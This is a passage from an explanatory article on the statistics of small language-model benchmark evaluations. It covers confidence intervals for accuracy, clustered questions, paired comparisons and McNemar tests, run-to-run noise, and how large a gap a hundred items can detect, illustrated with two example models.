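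The Wilson interval's coverage can also be too low. For 100 items, Agresti and Coull put its lowest coverage at 83.8%, at true accuracies of 0.2% and 99.8%. Coverage falls below 90% on only 0.2% of the accuracy scale, so this would rarely affect a comparison of models.

### What Miller's advice changes at a hundred items

Miller recommends the textbook calculation and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated. Miller says the central limit theorem applies to any evaluation with scores of finite variance and "a large number of questions", but doesn't set a minimum. Bowyer and colleagues don't set one either, and chose "a few hundred" for their full title to avoid implying a sharp cut-off. They object that it is hard to tell in advance whether a given number is large enough, while better intervals take no extra work.

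How much the textbook and Wilson intervals differ depends on the score as much as on the number of items. At 71%, they differ by less than one point at either end with 100 items and by about 0.1 points with 1,000. With 20 items and a score of 70%, the upper ends are more than four points apart. At 98%, the lower ends differ by 2.3 points with 100 items and by 0.2 with 1,000. With a hundred items, an evaluator can therefore follow Miller without harm if the model scores in the sixties or seventies, but should follow Bowyer and colleagues if it scores in the nineties.

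A simulation by the job-search company Indeed, published on its engineering blog in July 2026, supports this reading for the bootstrap. It repeated a 100-item test 2,000 times on a simulated model with a true accuracy of 70%. The bootstrap interval covered the true accuracy 95.2% of the time and had an average width of 17.8 points, the same as A's textbook interval. Indeed found that the normal approximation and the bootstrap perform equally well for accuracy, but it prefers the bootstrap because it works unchanged for skewed quantities such as cost and response time. Because every run used an accuracy of 70%, the simulation does not test the failures near 100%.

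### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions on one passage, the same problem in ten languages, or many repairs to one software project. A model that misreads a passage will probably get most of the questions about it wrong, so five questions on one passage carry less information than five unrelated ones. If the evaluator draws whole groups, all five intervals above will be too narrow.

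Suppose that A's 100 items had been 20 randomly drawn passages with five questions each. With a score of 71%, A gets an average of 3.55 questions per passage right. The clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for such benchmarks, measures how far each passage's count strays from that average:

| Right answers out of 5 | Passages | Distance from 3.55 | Squared distances, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
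| 5 | 8 | +1.45 | 16.82 |
| 4 | 5 | +0.45 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.55 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.55 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 3 | −2.55 | 19.51 |
| 0 | 1 | −3.55 | 12.60 |
| Total | 20 | | 52.95 |

The clustered standard error is the square root of the total, divided by the number of items, which is √52.95 / 100, or 7.3 points. If the answers had been independent, the total would have been about 100 × 0.71 × 0.29, or 20.6, giving the ordinary standard error of 4.5 points. Accounting for the passages widens the 95% interval around 71 from 62.1–79.9 to 56.7–85.3. Ignoring them would give an interval less than two thirds as wide as it should be.

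The same calculation is often written with the ordinary standard error in it:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where s is an item's score, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. If items in a group tend to succeed and fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products cancel out.

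Miller computed both the ordinary and the clustered standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, a set of reading questions from school examinations. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 3.05 times on DROP, another reading benchmark.

Drawing single items at random from the whole list mostly avoids the problem. As with MMLU's related subjects, grouping then has no effect on the standard error for benchmark accuracy and a small effect for generalized accuracy. DROP has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, so a question in a random draw of 100 shares its passage with only about 0.16 other drawn questions on average. At the correlation that Miller's ratio implies, this would raise the standard error for generalized accuracy by about 4%. The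 problem arises mainly when an evaluator saves effort by drawing a few passages, templates or software projects and using many items from each.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured that damage at 100 items using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark made of variants of mathematics templates. Qiu took a small open model's stored answers and drew 1,000 sets of 100 problems under each of four sampling plans, keeping the mix of difficulty the same. Each problem's score was the share of 16 attempts that were correct, so it varies less than a score from a single attempt.

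| Plan | Typical chance error, in points | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, although the chance error more than tripled. With ten templates, the interval missed the true score about half the time.

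The last column uses a bootstrap that draws whole templates instead of single problems, which keeps related problems together. This helps a great deal, but with ten templates the intervals still contain the true score less often than they should, because ten groups give only a rough estimate of how much groups differ. The clustered standard error has the same limitation. In a more extreme test on SWE-bench Verified, Qiu took all 40 tasks from a single software project, and the interval from a bootstrap over projects never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample.

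The remedy is to borrow information from outside the draw. Survey statisticians describe grouping by the design effect, which widens the interval by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. If ρ is 0, the factor is 1. If ρ is 1, the items in a group all succeed or fail together, and a group of ten counts as a single item. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from answers to 15 other questions and their variants, so for ten problems per template the factor is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. Intervals widened in this way covered the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the grouped plans.

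An evaluator can estimate ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that three earlier submissions to the public leaderboard predicted the effect of grouping for a typical new system almost as well as ten. ρ was only about 0.04 there, because software projects differ much less in difficulty than mathematics templates do. It also varied from system to system, so an evaluator should recompute it once the new results are in.

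Bowyer and colleagues tested a Bayesian model for grouped items, in which the language model's chance of success varies from passage to passage around its overall accuracy. In their simulations, the Bayesian model was the only method with the right coverage at every size, while the clustered standard error gave too little coverage on small sets. It is the better choice when an evaluator has few groups and no earlier results, although its prior for how much the groups differ then strongly affects the interval's width.

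### Reporting a score on a hundred items

The Wilson interval is the best default for a hundred items drawn one by one and scored right or wrong. It has a closed formula, stays between 0% and 100%, and needs no prior. The Bayesian beta interval gives almost the same numbers and is just as defensible. Either takes one or two lines of code in the statistics library SciPy.

An evaluator without software can use Agresti and Coull's shortcut, which adds two right and two wrong answers and then applies the textbook formula. For A, that gives 73 right out of 104 and an interval of 61.4% to 79.0%. Brown and colleagues recommend this version for tests with more than 40 items because it is simple and close to the Wilson interval.

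The exact interval is worth its extra width when the evaluator needs a guarantee, for example when a model must exceed a fixed threshold before someone uses it for a sensitive job. The bootstrap suits scores that are not plain percentages. The report should state the method, the confidence level and the number of right answers, for example "71 of 100 right, 95% Wilson interval 61.5% to 79.0%". The count lets readers recompute the interval by another method.

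Many published charts use narrower bars that show one standard error on either side of the score. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, objects that such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, although people tend to treat it as nearly certain to. A's bar would run from 66.5 to 75.5 and B's from 57.1 to 66.9, so they would barely overlap. If B had one fewer right answer, the bars would not overlap at all, and many people would conclude that A had clearly won. Yet the Wilson intervals for the actual scores overlap from 61.5 to 70.9.

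Labels are often missing as well. Arawjo found that Scale AI, a company that runs public leaderboards, calls its margins only a "range", and that Anthropic described some of its bars as bootstrapped without stating a confidence level. Among the reports Arawjo found, only one, by the evaluation organisation METR, used 95% intervals as error bars. Miller's suggestion to print the standard error in brackets under each score is safer, provided that a label identifies it, because readers are less likely to judge a gap by eye from numbers in a table. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the half-width of the textbook 95% interval.

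Replacing short bars with 95% intervals gives a better picture of the uncertainty in each score, but it can lead readers to dismiss a real gap. Arawjo notes that two 95% bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, meaning that two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. Bars can overlap somewhat while the difference is still statistically significant, so overlap between A's and B's intervals doesn't settle whether A is better.

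## The confidence interval around the gap between two models

To judge whether A is more accurate than B, an evaluator needs a confidence interval around the nine-point gap itself. The interval's width depends on whether the two models answered the same questions and, if so, on how often both got a question right or both got it wrong.

### Why checking for overlap is the wrong test

The textbook intervals for two models overlap unless the gap between their scores exceeds the sum of the half-widths, 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B). With standard errors of 4.54 points for A and 4.85 for B, that sum is 18.4 points. This threshold is too high when the models are tested on separate draws of questions, because it allows for A's score being too high by its full margin while B's is too low by its own. On separate draws the two chance errors are independent, so they are rarely both large and in opposite directions.

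Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is significant at the 5% level. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, give an example in which the intervals run from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84, yet a test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, however, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

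Narrower intervals make a better visual check. In simulations, the ecology study *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that checking whether 84% intervals overlap closely reproduces a 5% test. The 84% intervals for A and B run from 64.6 to 77.4 and from 55.2 to 68.8, so they overlap too. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* describes a similar rule of thumb that psychologists use, that two averages differ significantly if they are more than about three standard errors apart. Both rules are for separate samples, and they fail for two models that answered the same items because two separate intervals don't show how often the models agree.

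### Separate draws and a shared draw

The variance of the gap between two scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If the evaluator draws a separate hundred items for each model, the covariance is zero, and the standard error of the gap is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(4.54² + 4.85²) = 6.6 points.

The 95% interval for the gap is 9 ± 13.0 points, or −4.0 to 22.0. It contains zero, so the observed gap of nine points is compatible with two equally accurate models, and also with A being 20 points better.

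Because models tend to fail on the same items, the covariance on a shared draw is usually positive, and subtracting it makes the variance smaller. The easiest way to calculate the result is to give each item a single score: +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or neither is. The average of these scores is the accuracy gap. Their variance is the average square minus the square of the average. With b items that only A gets right and c that only B gets right, out of n, this gives

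SE of the gap = √( ((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n ).

For A and B, b is 16 and c is 7. The variance is 0.23 − 0.0081 = 0.2219, so the standard error is √0.002219, or 4.7 points. The 95% interval is 9 ± 9.2 points, or −0.2 to 18.2. Miller recommends this paired calculation wherever possible and calls the gain in precision "free" because it needs no more answers from either model.

The gap comes entirely from the 23 discordant items, which only one of the models gets right. The other 77 only add to the total that the lead is divided by. A's lead is 9 ± 9.2 items. If the models had agreed on 700 more items, the lead would be 9 ± 9.4 items, but that would be 1.1 percentage points instead of 9.

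Two accuracies alone therefore don't determine how certain a gap is. All four rows below have A at 71 and B at 62:

| Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Paired 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 9 | 0 | 3.4 to 14.6 |
| 55 | 16 | 7 | −0.2 to 18.2 |
| 44 | 27 | 18 | −4.0 to 22.0 |
| 33 | 38 | 29 | −6.9 to 24.9 |

In the first row, A correctly answers every item that B does, plus nine more, so the gap is clearly significant even though B's score of 62 lies inside A's interval. In the third row, the models' results are unrelated, and the paired interval matches the unpaired one. In the last row, the models tend to succeed on different items, which is rare for language models and makes the paired interval wider than the unpaired one.

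If the questions are drawn in whole groups of related items, the differences need the same correction as single scores. Miller adds up the differences within each group, then squares each sum.

### The McNemar test

If A and B were equally accurate, each discordant item would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the 23 discordant items would behave like 23 tosses of a fair coin. In the McNemar test, the evaluator calculates how often such tosses would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 7.

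Of the 8,388,608 possible sequences of 23 tosses, 390,656 (4.7%) have 16 or more heads. The test doubles this figure to include equally uneven splits in B's favour, which gives a p-value of 0.093. Two equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eleven.

This is the exact version of the test, and it is too cautious. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split (0.029) from the exact p-value, giving 0.064. The asymptotic version approximates the coin-toss distribution with a bell curve. It divides the lead by the square root of the number of discordant items, 9/√23 = 1.88, which gives a p-value of 0.061.

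Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version finds a difference where none exists. They covered 9,595 combinations of sample size, success rate and correlation, with between 10 and 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of cases, and ideally not far below that, since a test that rarely raises false alarms also misses more real differences. These are the rates for 65 to 100 pairs:

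| Version | p-value for 16 against 7 | Average false alarm rate | Highest false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.093 | 2.63% | 3.67% |
| Mid-p | 0.064 | 4.16% | 4.95% |
| Asymptotic | 0.061 | 4.76% | 5.35% |

The mid-p version did not exceed 5% in any of the combinations. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting the exact version and recommend the mid-p version in all situations.

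The choice between the exact and mid-p versions can change whether a gap is significant at the 5% level. One of their examples is a trial in which 16 cancer patients changed in one direction after a treatment and 6 in the other. The exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035. A and B would have the same two p-values if B had got one fewer of its seven items right. When one item out of a hundred can move a result across the 5% line, it makes more sense to report the p-value and the interval than to say whether the gap is significant.

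### Better intervals for small draws

The paired interval of −0.2 to 18.2 has the same weakness as the textbook interval for one score, and it does worst when there are few discordant items. If two models agreed on all hundred items, the interval would have zero width, wrongly implying that their accuracies are certain to be equal. Reed (2023) compared five simple methods in *Closed Form Confidence Intervals for Small Sample Matched Proportions* and concluded that evaluators should replace the textbook interval with the Agresti-Min interval.

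The Agresti-Min interval adds half an item to each of the four cells of the table (both right, only A, only B, neither) and then applies the textbook formula, as MRC CBU's *R code for running Agresti-Min CI for difference in paired proportions* sets out. For A and B:

1. The discordant counts become 16.5 and 7.5, and the number of items becomes 102.
2. The centre of the interval is (16.5 − 7.5)/102, or 8.8 points.
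3. The standard error is √(24 − 9²/102)/102, or 4.7 points.
4. The interval is 8.8 ± 9.3, or −0.4 to 18.1.

If the models agreed on all hundred items, this method would give an interval of about two points either side of zero.

Tango's interval, published in 1998, applies Wilson's idea to the gap, recalculating the standard error for each possible gap. For A and B it runs from −0.4 to 18.8. Its main attraction is that it excludes zero exactly when the asymptotic McNemar test is significant, but calculating it requires software, such as Laud's package. PSI AIMS's *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS* describes a third method, by Bonett and Price, which adds one to each discordant count and gives −0.6 to 18.3.

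A Bayesian interval starts from a prior over the probabilities of the four cells. If the prior treats every combination of these probabilities as equally plausible, the results for A and B give an interval of about −0.5 to 18.0. Unlike the other methods, this one also gives a probability that A is more accurate on the full benchmark, which is 96.8%. Under this prior, the probability that B is better always equals half the mid-p value, so the two approaches differ here only in interpretation. An evaluator with good reason to expect two nearly identical models should use a prior concentrated on small gaps, which would lower the 96.8%.

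Bowyer and colleagues tested a more elaborate Bayesian model in simulations. It gives each language model its own accuracy and adds a parameter for the correlation between their results, with a prior that favours positive correlation. On small paired comparisons, the textbook and bootstrap intervals contained the true gap less often than they should, while the Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level. As in their single-score simulations, the data followed the Bayesian model's assumptions, which gave it an advantage.

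If one model alone answers 16 questions correctly and the other alone answers 7, the choice among these methods moves either end of the interval by less than a point. Pairing the results by question matters far more, because it cuts the half-width from 13 points to 9. The Agresti-Min interval is a sensible default because it is easy to compute by hand and still works when the models rarely disagree.

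### Run-to-run noise

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so if model A got 71 items right, a second run on the same list might give it 68 or 74. The intervals above already include this run-to-run noise, because each result depends on both which item the evaluator drew and how the model happened to answer it. Separating these two sources of noise shows what a second run would achieve.

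Suppose that a model has its own chance of success on each item. The variance of its results then splits into two parts that add up:

- The **item part** is the variance of these chances from item to item. It is large if the model nearly always gets some items right and nearly always gets others wrong.
- The **answer part** is the average variance of repeated answers to the same item. For an item with a 50% chance it is 0.25, and for one with a 95% chance it is 0.05.

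For a model with 71% accuracy, the total variance is 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.206, however it is split between the item part and the answer part. It is all in the item part if the model answers each item the same way every time, and all in the answer part if the model has a 71% chance of being right on every item. Miller works through an intermediate case, in which the chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The item part is then 1/12 and the answer part 1/6, so two thirds of the variance comes from the answers.

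In a paired comparison, the item part of the gap's variance is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' chances of answering correctly. It shrinks when the same items are hard for both models, and it would be zero if A were better than B by the same amount on every item. The answer parts of both models still count in full, because A's luck on an item is independent of B's.

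When the same model runs twice on the same questions, the choice of questions contributes nothing to the accuracy gap between the runs, so any gap is run-to-run noise.

### How large the two parts are in practice

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025, revised 2026) measured both the item part and the answer part of the variance on real benchmarks. Wang compared every model with every other on the same items, more than 100,000 pairs in all, and computed the paired variance for each pair. The SWE-bench Verified results came from the public leaderboard, with one answer per item. For MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem, enough to measure the two parts separately.

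For two models of similar accuracy p, the paired variance turned out to be close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's results. The standard error of the gap is therefore about the same as that of one score, whereas it would be 1.4 times as large if the models were tested on separate draws of questions.

Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which two language models have the same chance of success on each item, and these chances follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. This distribution is U-shaped, so most items are almost always right or almost always wrong. A single model's variance, p(1 − p), then splits evenly between the item part and the answer part. The item part cancels in the gap, and the answer part counts twice, once for each model, so the gap's variance is also p(1 − p).

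The rule fits A and B well. It predicts a paired variance of 0.206 from A's accuracy and 0.236 from B's, and the actual value is 0.222. By the same reasoning, if A's chances of answering each item correctly follow the U-shaped distribution, the gap between two of its own runs on the same hundred items has a standard error of 4.5 points. One pair of runs in twenty would then differ by about nine points or more.

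Wang also finds that the answer part is usually larger. On MATH500, the standard error from the item part was typically less than half that from the answer part, so the item part made up less than a fifth of the variance. The split depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, the answer part dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and the item part at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

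The rule has exceptions. When models are close to guessing on a multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU, their results are nearly unrelated, so the variance of the gap is closer to the unpaired value. Other exceptions are models that choose a final answer with a fixed filter, or that run on software that makes their answers more repeatable than they should be. All of Wang's data come from benchmarks that test correctness, and the study does not correct for groups of related items.

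### Asking again or adding items

If an evaluator runs each model K times on the same n items and averages the results for each item, the variance of the gap is

(item part + answer part / K) / n.

More items reduce both parts, while more runs reduce only the answer part. For a fixed number of answers, using new items is therefore always at least as good as repeating old ones. The table applies the formula to A and B, whose total is 0.222, and gives the standard error of the gap in points for a large benchmark. One column assumes the answer part is four fifths of the total, about the proportion on MATH500, and the other assumes it is one fifth.

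| Plan | Answers per model | Answer part is four fifths | Item part is four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, once | 100 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 100 items, twice | 200 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 200 items, once | 200 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 items, 5 times | 500 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 500 items, once | 500 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 items, unlimited runs | no limit | 2.1 | 4.2 |

A second run on the same items narrows the interval nearly as much as a second hundred items when most of the variance comes from randomness in the models' answers, but even unlimited runs barely help when most of it comes from which items were drawn. An evaluator with thousands of unused items should draw more of them in either case.

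Repeated runs make sense mainly when there are no more items to draw. After an evaluator has run all 198 items of GPQA Diamond, the estimate of benchmark accuracy has no item-sampling error, and further runs can shrink the remaining error as far as the budget allows. An estimate of generalized accuracy still has item-sampling error. Repeated runs are also the better choice if new items are expensive, for example because experts have to write them or grade the answers.

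Comparisons between closely related models gain the most. Wang describes two versions of a coding model that were trained from the same checkpoint and tested repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks during training. The item part of the standard error was only about a sixth as large as the answer part. The two versions could not be told apart in an unpaired analysis. In a paired analysis of one answer per task, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5.

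On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models with about 50% accuracy need a gap of 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05 in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. With pairing and averaging over many answers, a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough.

To find out how the variance splits on a particular draw, an evaluator needs at least two runs of each model, with the result of every item:

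1. For each model and item, compute the variance of the repeated results, dividing by K − 1. Average over the items and add the two models' averages. This is the answer part.
2. For each item, subtract B's average result from A's, and compute the variance of these differences over the items.
3. Subtract the answer part divided by K. What remains is the item part.

The third step matters because averages over a few runs still contain some run-to-run noise. With five answers per item on MATH500, Wang found that skipping this step caused a typical error of about 70% in the item part, even with 2,000 items. Estimating run-to-run noise by comparing the total scores of several runs is much less precise than using the item results. In Wang's example of 100 coin-flip items run five times, the estimate from the five totals had 500 times the variance of the estimate from the item results.

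If each model answers each of the 100 questions five times, the evaluator should average the five scores for each question and treat the 100 averages as the data. Miller warns that pooling the 500 answers as if they were independent gives the wrong standard error.

Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers can increase the item part of the variance. In Miller's example, a model's chances of success on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance becomes either 0% or 100%. The answer part disappears, but the item part triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions doesn't reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the chances are spread evenly between 33% and 100%. For multiple-choice questions that a model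 answers without writing out its reasoning, Miller suggests using the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer as the score, which removes the answer part without changing the temperature.

With enough runs, even a difference too small to matter becomes statistically significant. An average over runs can also favour the wrong model for some uses. Wang imagines one model that solves every problem 10% of the time and another that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, but if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, the first will solve every problem given enough attempts.

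### When only the totals are public

Many published comparisons give only two percentages, so the number of discordant items is unknown. Several leaderboards, including those of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, release item results, so these are worth looking for first.

The unpaired formula doesn't need item results, and Miller points out that it remains valid when the two scores come from different random subsets of a benchmark. If the models answered the same items, it usually gives an interval that is too wide. A gap that is significant by the unpaired formula is then almost certainly significant when pairing is taken into account, but one that isn't may still be real. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gives unpaired intervals of about seven points either side of the HumanEval scores. By that method, two models must differ by about ten points for the gap to be significant, and Wang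 notes that many of the gaps in the report are smaller.

The totals also limit how certain a gap can be. If A leads B by four items on a shared list, the evidence for A is strongest when A gets right every item that B does. The discordant items then split four to none, and the mid-p value is 0.0625. A lead of four items or fewer therefore can't reach the 5% level, however many items the list contains.

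For models that answered the same items once each, Wang's rule gives a better estimate than the unpaired formula, as long as neither score is close to guessing. Applied to A's score, it gives a gap of 9 ± 8.9 points, which just excludes zero. Applied to B's score, it gives 9 ± 9.5, which includes zero. Using the average of the two scores is fairer and gives 9 ± 9.3. The rule is good enough to tell a gap of 3 points from one of 15, but not to determine whether a gap this close to the margin of error differs from zero.

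If the publisher gives a correlation between the two models' results, as Miller recommends, no rule of thumb is necessary. The paired standard error is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation),

and for A and B, with a correlation of 0.50, this gives the same 4.7 points as the item-by-item table.

A margin based only on repeated runs of the same tasks is defensible for benchmark accuracy but too narrow for generalized accuracy, because it leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. The paper that introduced Terminal-Bench computed its margins this way, which Wang considers a mistake.

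## How large a gap a hundred questions can establish

A's 9-point lead over B on a hundred questions has a p-value of 0.064, just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Before the test, an evaluator can calculate how large a gap a hundred questions are likely to detect. The probability that a test detects a true gap of a given size is called its power, and evaluators usually aim for a power of 80%.

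### From the standard error to the detectable gap

A test at the 5% level finds a difference when the observed gap is larger than 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps scatter around the true gap in a bell curve. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all draws land above that line and half below it, so the power is only 50%. To reach 80%, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The smallest detectable gap is therefore

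(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.80 × √(d/n),

where d is the share of discordant items and n the number of items. The exact variance also subtracts the square of the gap, which nobody knows in advance. Leaving it out changes little: for a hundred items, it raises the result from 12.9 points to 13.4.

The formula gives these gaps, in percentage points, for a very large benchmark where 23% of items are discordant, as they are for A and B. The last column uses an easier standard, which requires only that the better model come out ahead on 80% of draws.

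| Items | Standard error of the gap | Gap a test finds on 80% of draws | Gap ranked correctly on 80% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 13.4 | 4.0 |
| 250 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

If A really is nine points better than B, a test of a hundred items will show a significant difference only about 47% of the time. To raise that to 80%, solving the formula for n gives 7.85 × 0.222 / 0.09², or about 215 items, where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 and 0.222 is the paired variance. If the models were tested on separate draws, each would need about 430 items.

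The formula agrees with a measurement on real data. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, compared ways of choosing which frames of a long video to show a model before it answers a question. Lin puts the detectable gap for 200 questions between 8.3 and 10.4 points, and the formula gives 9.5 when 23% of items are discordant. Papers in that field often report gains of one to five points from a few hundred questions. Lin also drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the full set of 900, and in 35.8% of them the effect had the opposite sign to the effect on the full set.

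The discordant share matters as much as the number of items. Wang's rule puts it at about 25% for two models near 50% accuracy, 16% near 80% and 9% near 90%. The detectable gap on a hundred items is then 14, 11 and 8 points, respectively. The formula is unreliable when very few items are discordant. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing customer messages in twelve languages to the right department, tabulates detectable gaps at the stricter 1% level, where 3.42 replaces 2.80. For its 322 messages and 3% discordant items, the table gives 3.3 points, but two models that disagree on 3% of the items can't be more than three points apart. It is better to count items in such cases, since a lead of fewer than five can't reach the 5% level.

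The finite-population factor also lowers the threshold, to 9.5 points, if the hundred questions are drawn from GPQA Diamond's 198 and the goal is to estimate the gap on that full benchmark. Collecting several answers per question helps when much of the noise comes from the models answering differently from run to run. In a worked example by Miller, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5, which implies that about three quarters of the variance with one answer is run-to-run noise.

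### Calculators and the resolution ratio

Many sample-size calculators assume that each model answers a different set of questions, and it is easy to make mistakes when adapting them to models that answer the same set. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) tried multiplying the calculator's answer by one minus the correlation between the models. With three of the five tools and formulas checked, including the widely used program G*Power, this gave half the correct number of questions. For A and B, it gives 108 questions instead of 215.

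Kotawala also proposes a figure for published comparisons, the resolution ratio, which is the number of items in a benchmark divided by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size. For A and B it is 100/215, or 0.47. A gap that only just reaches the 5% level has a ratio of about 0.49, so the benchmark has about half the items needed to detect such a gap reliably. For a single pair of models, the ratio contains the same information as the p-value, expressed in terms of the number of items.

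Kotawala calculated the ratio for 40 comparisons among five open models on four public benchmarks. It fell below 1 in 11 of them, including all seven where the models were within two points of each other, but in none of the 23 where they were more than five points apart. To check the formula, Kotawala took three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points and drew a thousand samples for each, using the number of items given by the formula. McNemar's test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the samples for each pair.

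Evaluators can publish the detectable gap next to the scores, as *MedHELM* (2025) does for a set of medical benchmarks. Averaged over pairs of nine models, it ranges from 0.8 points on one benchmark to 8.7 on another. *MedHELM* cites these values as evidence that its differences are significant, but a detectable gap only describes how sensitive a test is. Each observed gap still needs its own confidence interval or p-value.

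### Why the right order is so much easier

A draw puts two models in the right order as soon as the observed gap is above zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap needs to be 0.84 standard errors, or four points on a hundred items. A significance test adds the 1.96 standard errors that the observed gap has to clear, and 2.80 is 3.3 times 0.84. For a hundred items with 23% discordant, the two standards compare as follows:

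| True gap, in points | Better model scores higher | Test finds the better model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 6% |
| 4 | 80% | 13% |
| 9 | 97% | 47% |
| 13.4 | 99.7% | 80% |

If two models are equally accurate, picking the higher scorer as the better model is wrong on every draw that isn't an exact tie, while a test at the 5% level wrongly declares a winner on only one draw in twenty. An evaluator who must choose between two equally priced models today loses nothing by taking the higher scorer, but someone who publishes that A is better than B needs the test. An observed lead of four points on a hundred items has a p-value of about 0.40, so it would not pass.

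### What Yauney and colleagues measured

Yauney and colleagues measured the easier standard directly, using the stored results of hundreds of models. Earlier work on statistical power, such as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), simulated comparisons from an assumed rate of agreement between two models.

Yauney and colleagues computed their agreement measure in three steps:

1. Take every pair of models and compute the accuracy gap on the full benchmark.
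2. Sort the pairs into groups by the size of the gap, in steps of half a point.
3. Within each group, count the share of pairs in which the better model also scores strictly higher on the small set. A tie counts as a failure.

The minimum detectable ability difference is the smallest gap at which a small question set ranks at least 80% of model pairs correctly. Yauney and colleagues measure ability by accuracy. If the minimum is five points, the small set ranks pairs five points apart correctly at least 80% of the time, but is unreliable for closer pairs.

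They used four benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 24 difficult reasoning tasks. For MMLU they had results from 366 models on a public leaderboard, and for the other three they started from 470 models on its successor. Each trial drew the small sets from a random half of the benchmark and tested them on 50 models that the selection methods had not learned from. They averaged over 50 trials, and for MMLU-Pro they extended some settings to 100 to check that the results had settled. The detectable differences on MMLU-Pro after 100 trials, with 95% intervals, were:

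| Items | Random draw | Anchor Points | tinyBenchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 ± 0.9 | 4.1 ± 1.2 | 5.2 ± 0.8 |
| 100 | 4.4 ± 0.6 | 3.7 ± 0.9 | 3.7 ± 0.6 |

At a hundred items, selecting items gains less than a point over a random draw, and the intervals overlap.

The figures measured on random items fit the calculation for A and B once ties count as failures. The better model must then lead by at least one whole item, which adds half an item to the required gap in the bell-curve approximation. With 23% of items discordant, the threshold for a hundred items rises from 4.0 points to 4.5, compared with a measured 4.4. For fifty items it is 6.7, compared with 6.6. Both measurements correspond to a discordant share of about 22%, which is plausible for models whose accuracies on MMLU-Pro run from 10% to 59%. Two models near 90% would disagree less often, and by Wang's rule a hundred items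 would rank them correctly 80% of the time once the gap reached about three points.

The agreement is looser for larger draws. Yauney and colleagues report differences of two points or less at 250 items, where the calculation gives 2.7. Their measure takes the lowest group that reaches 80%, so a group that reaches it by luck can lower the result. They advise using at least 500 random items to separate models two points apart, which matches the calculated 1.9. They also report two points or less for 200 GPQA items, but half of their version of GPQA has only 224 items, so such a draw includes nearly all of them.

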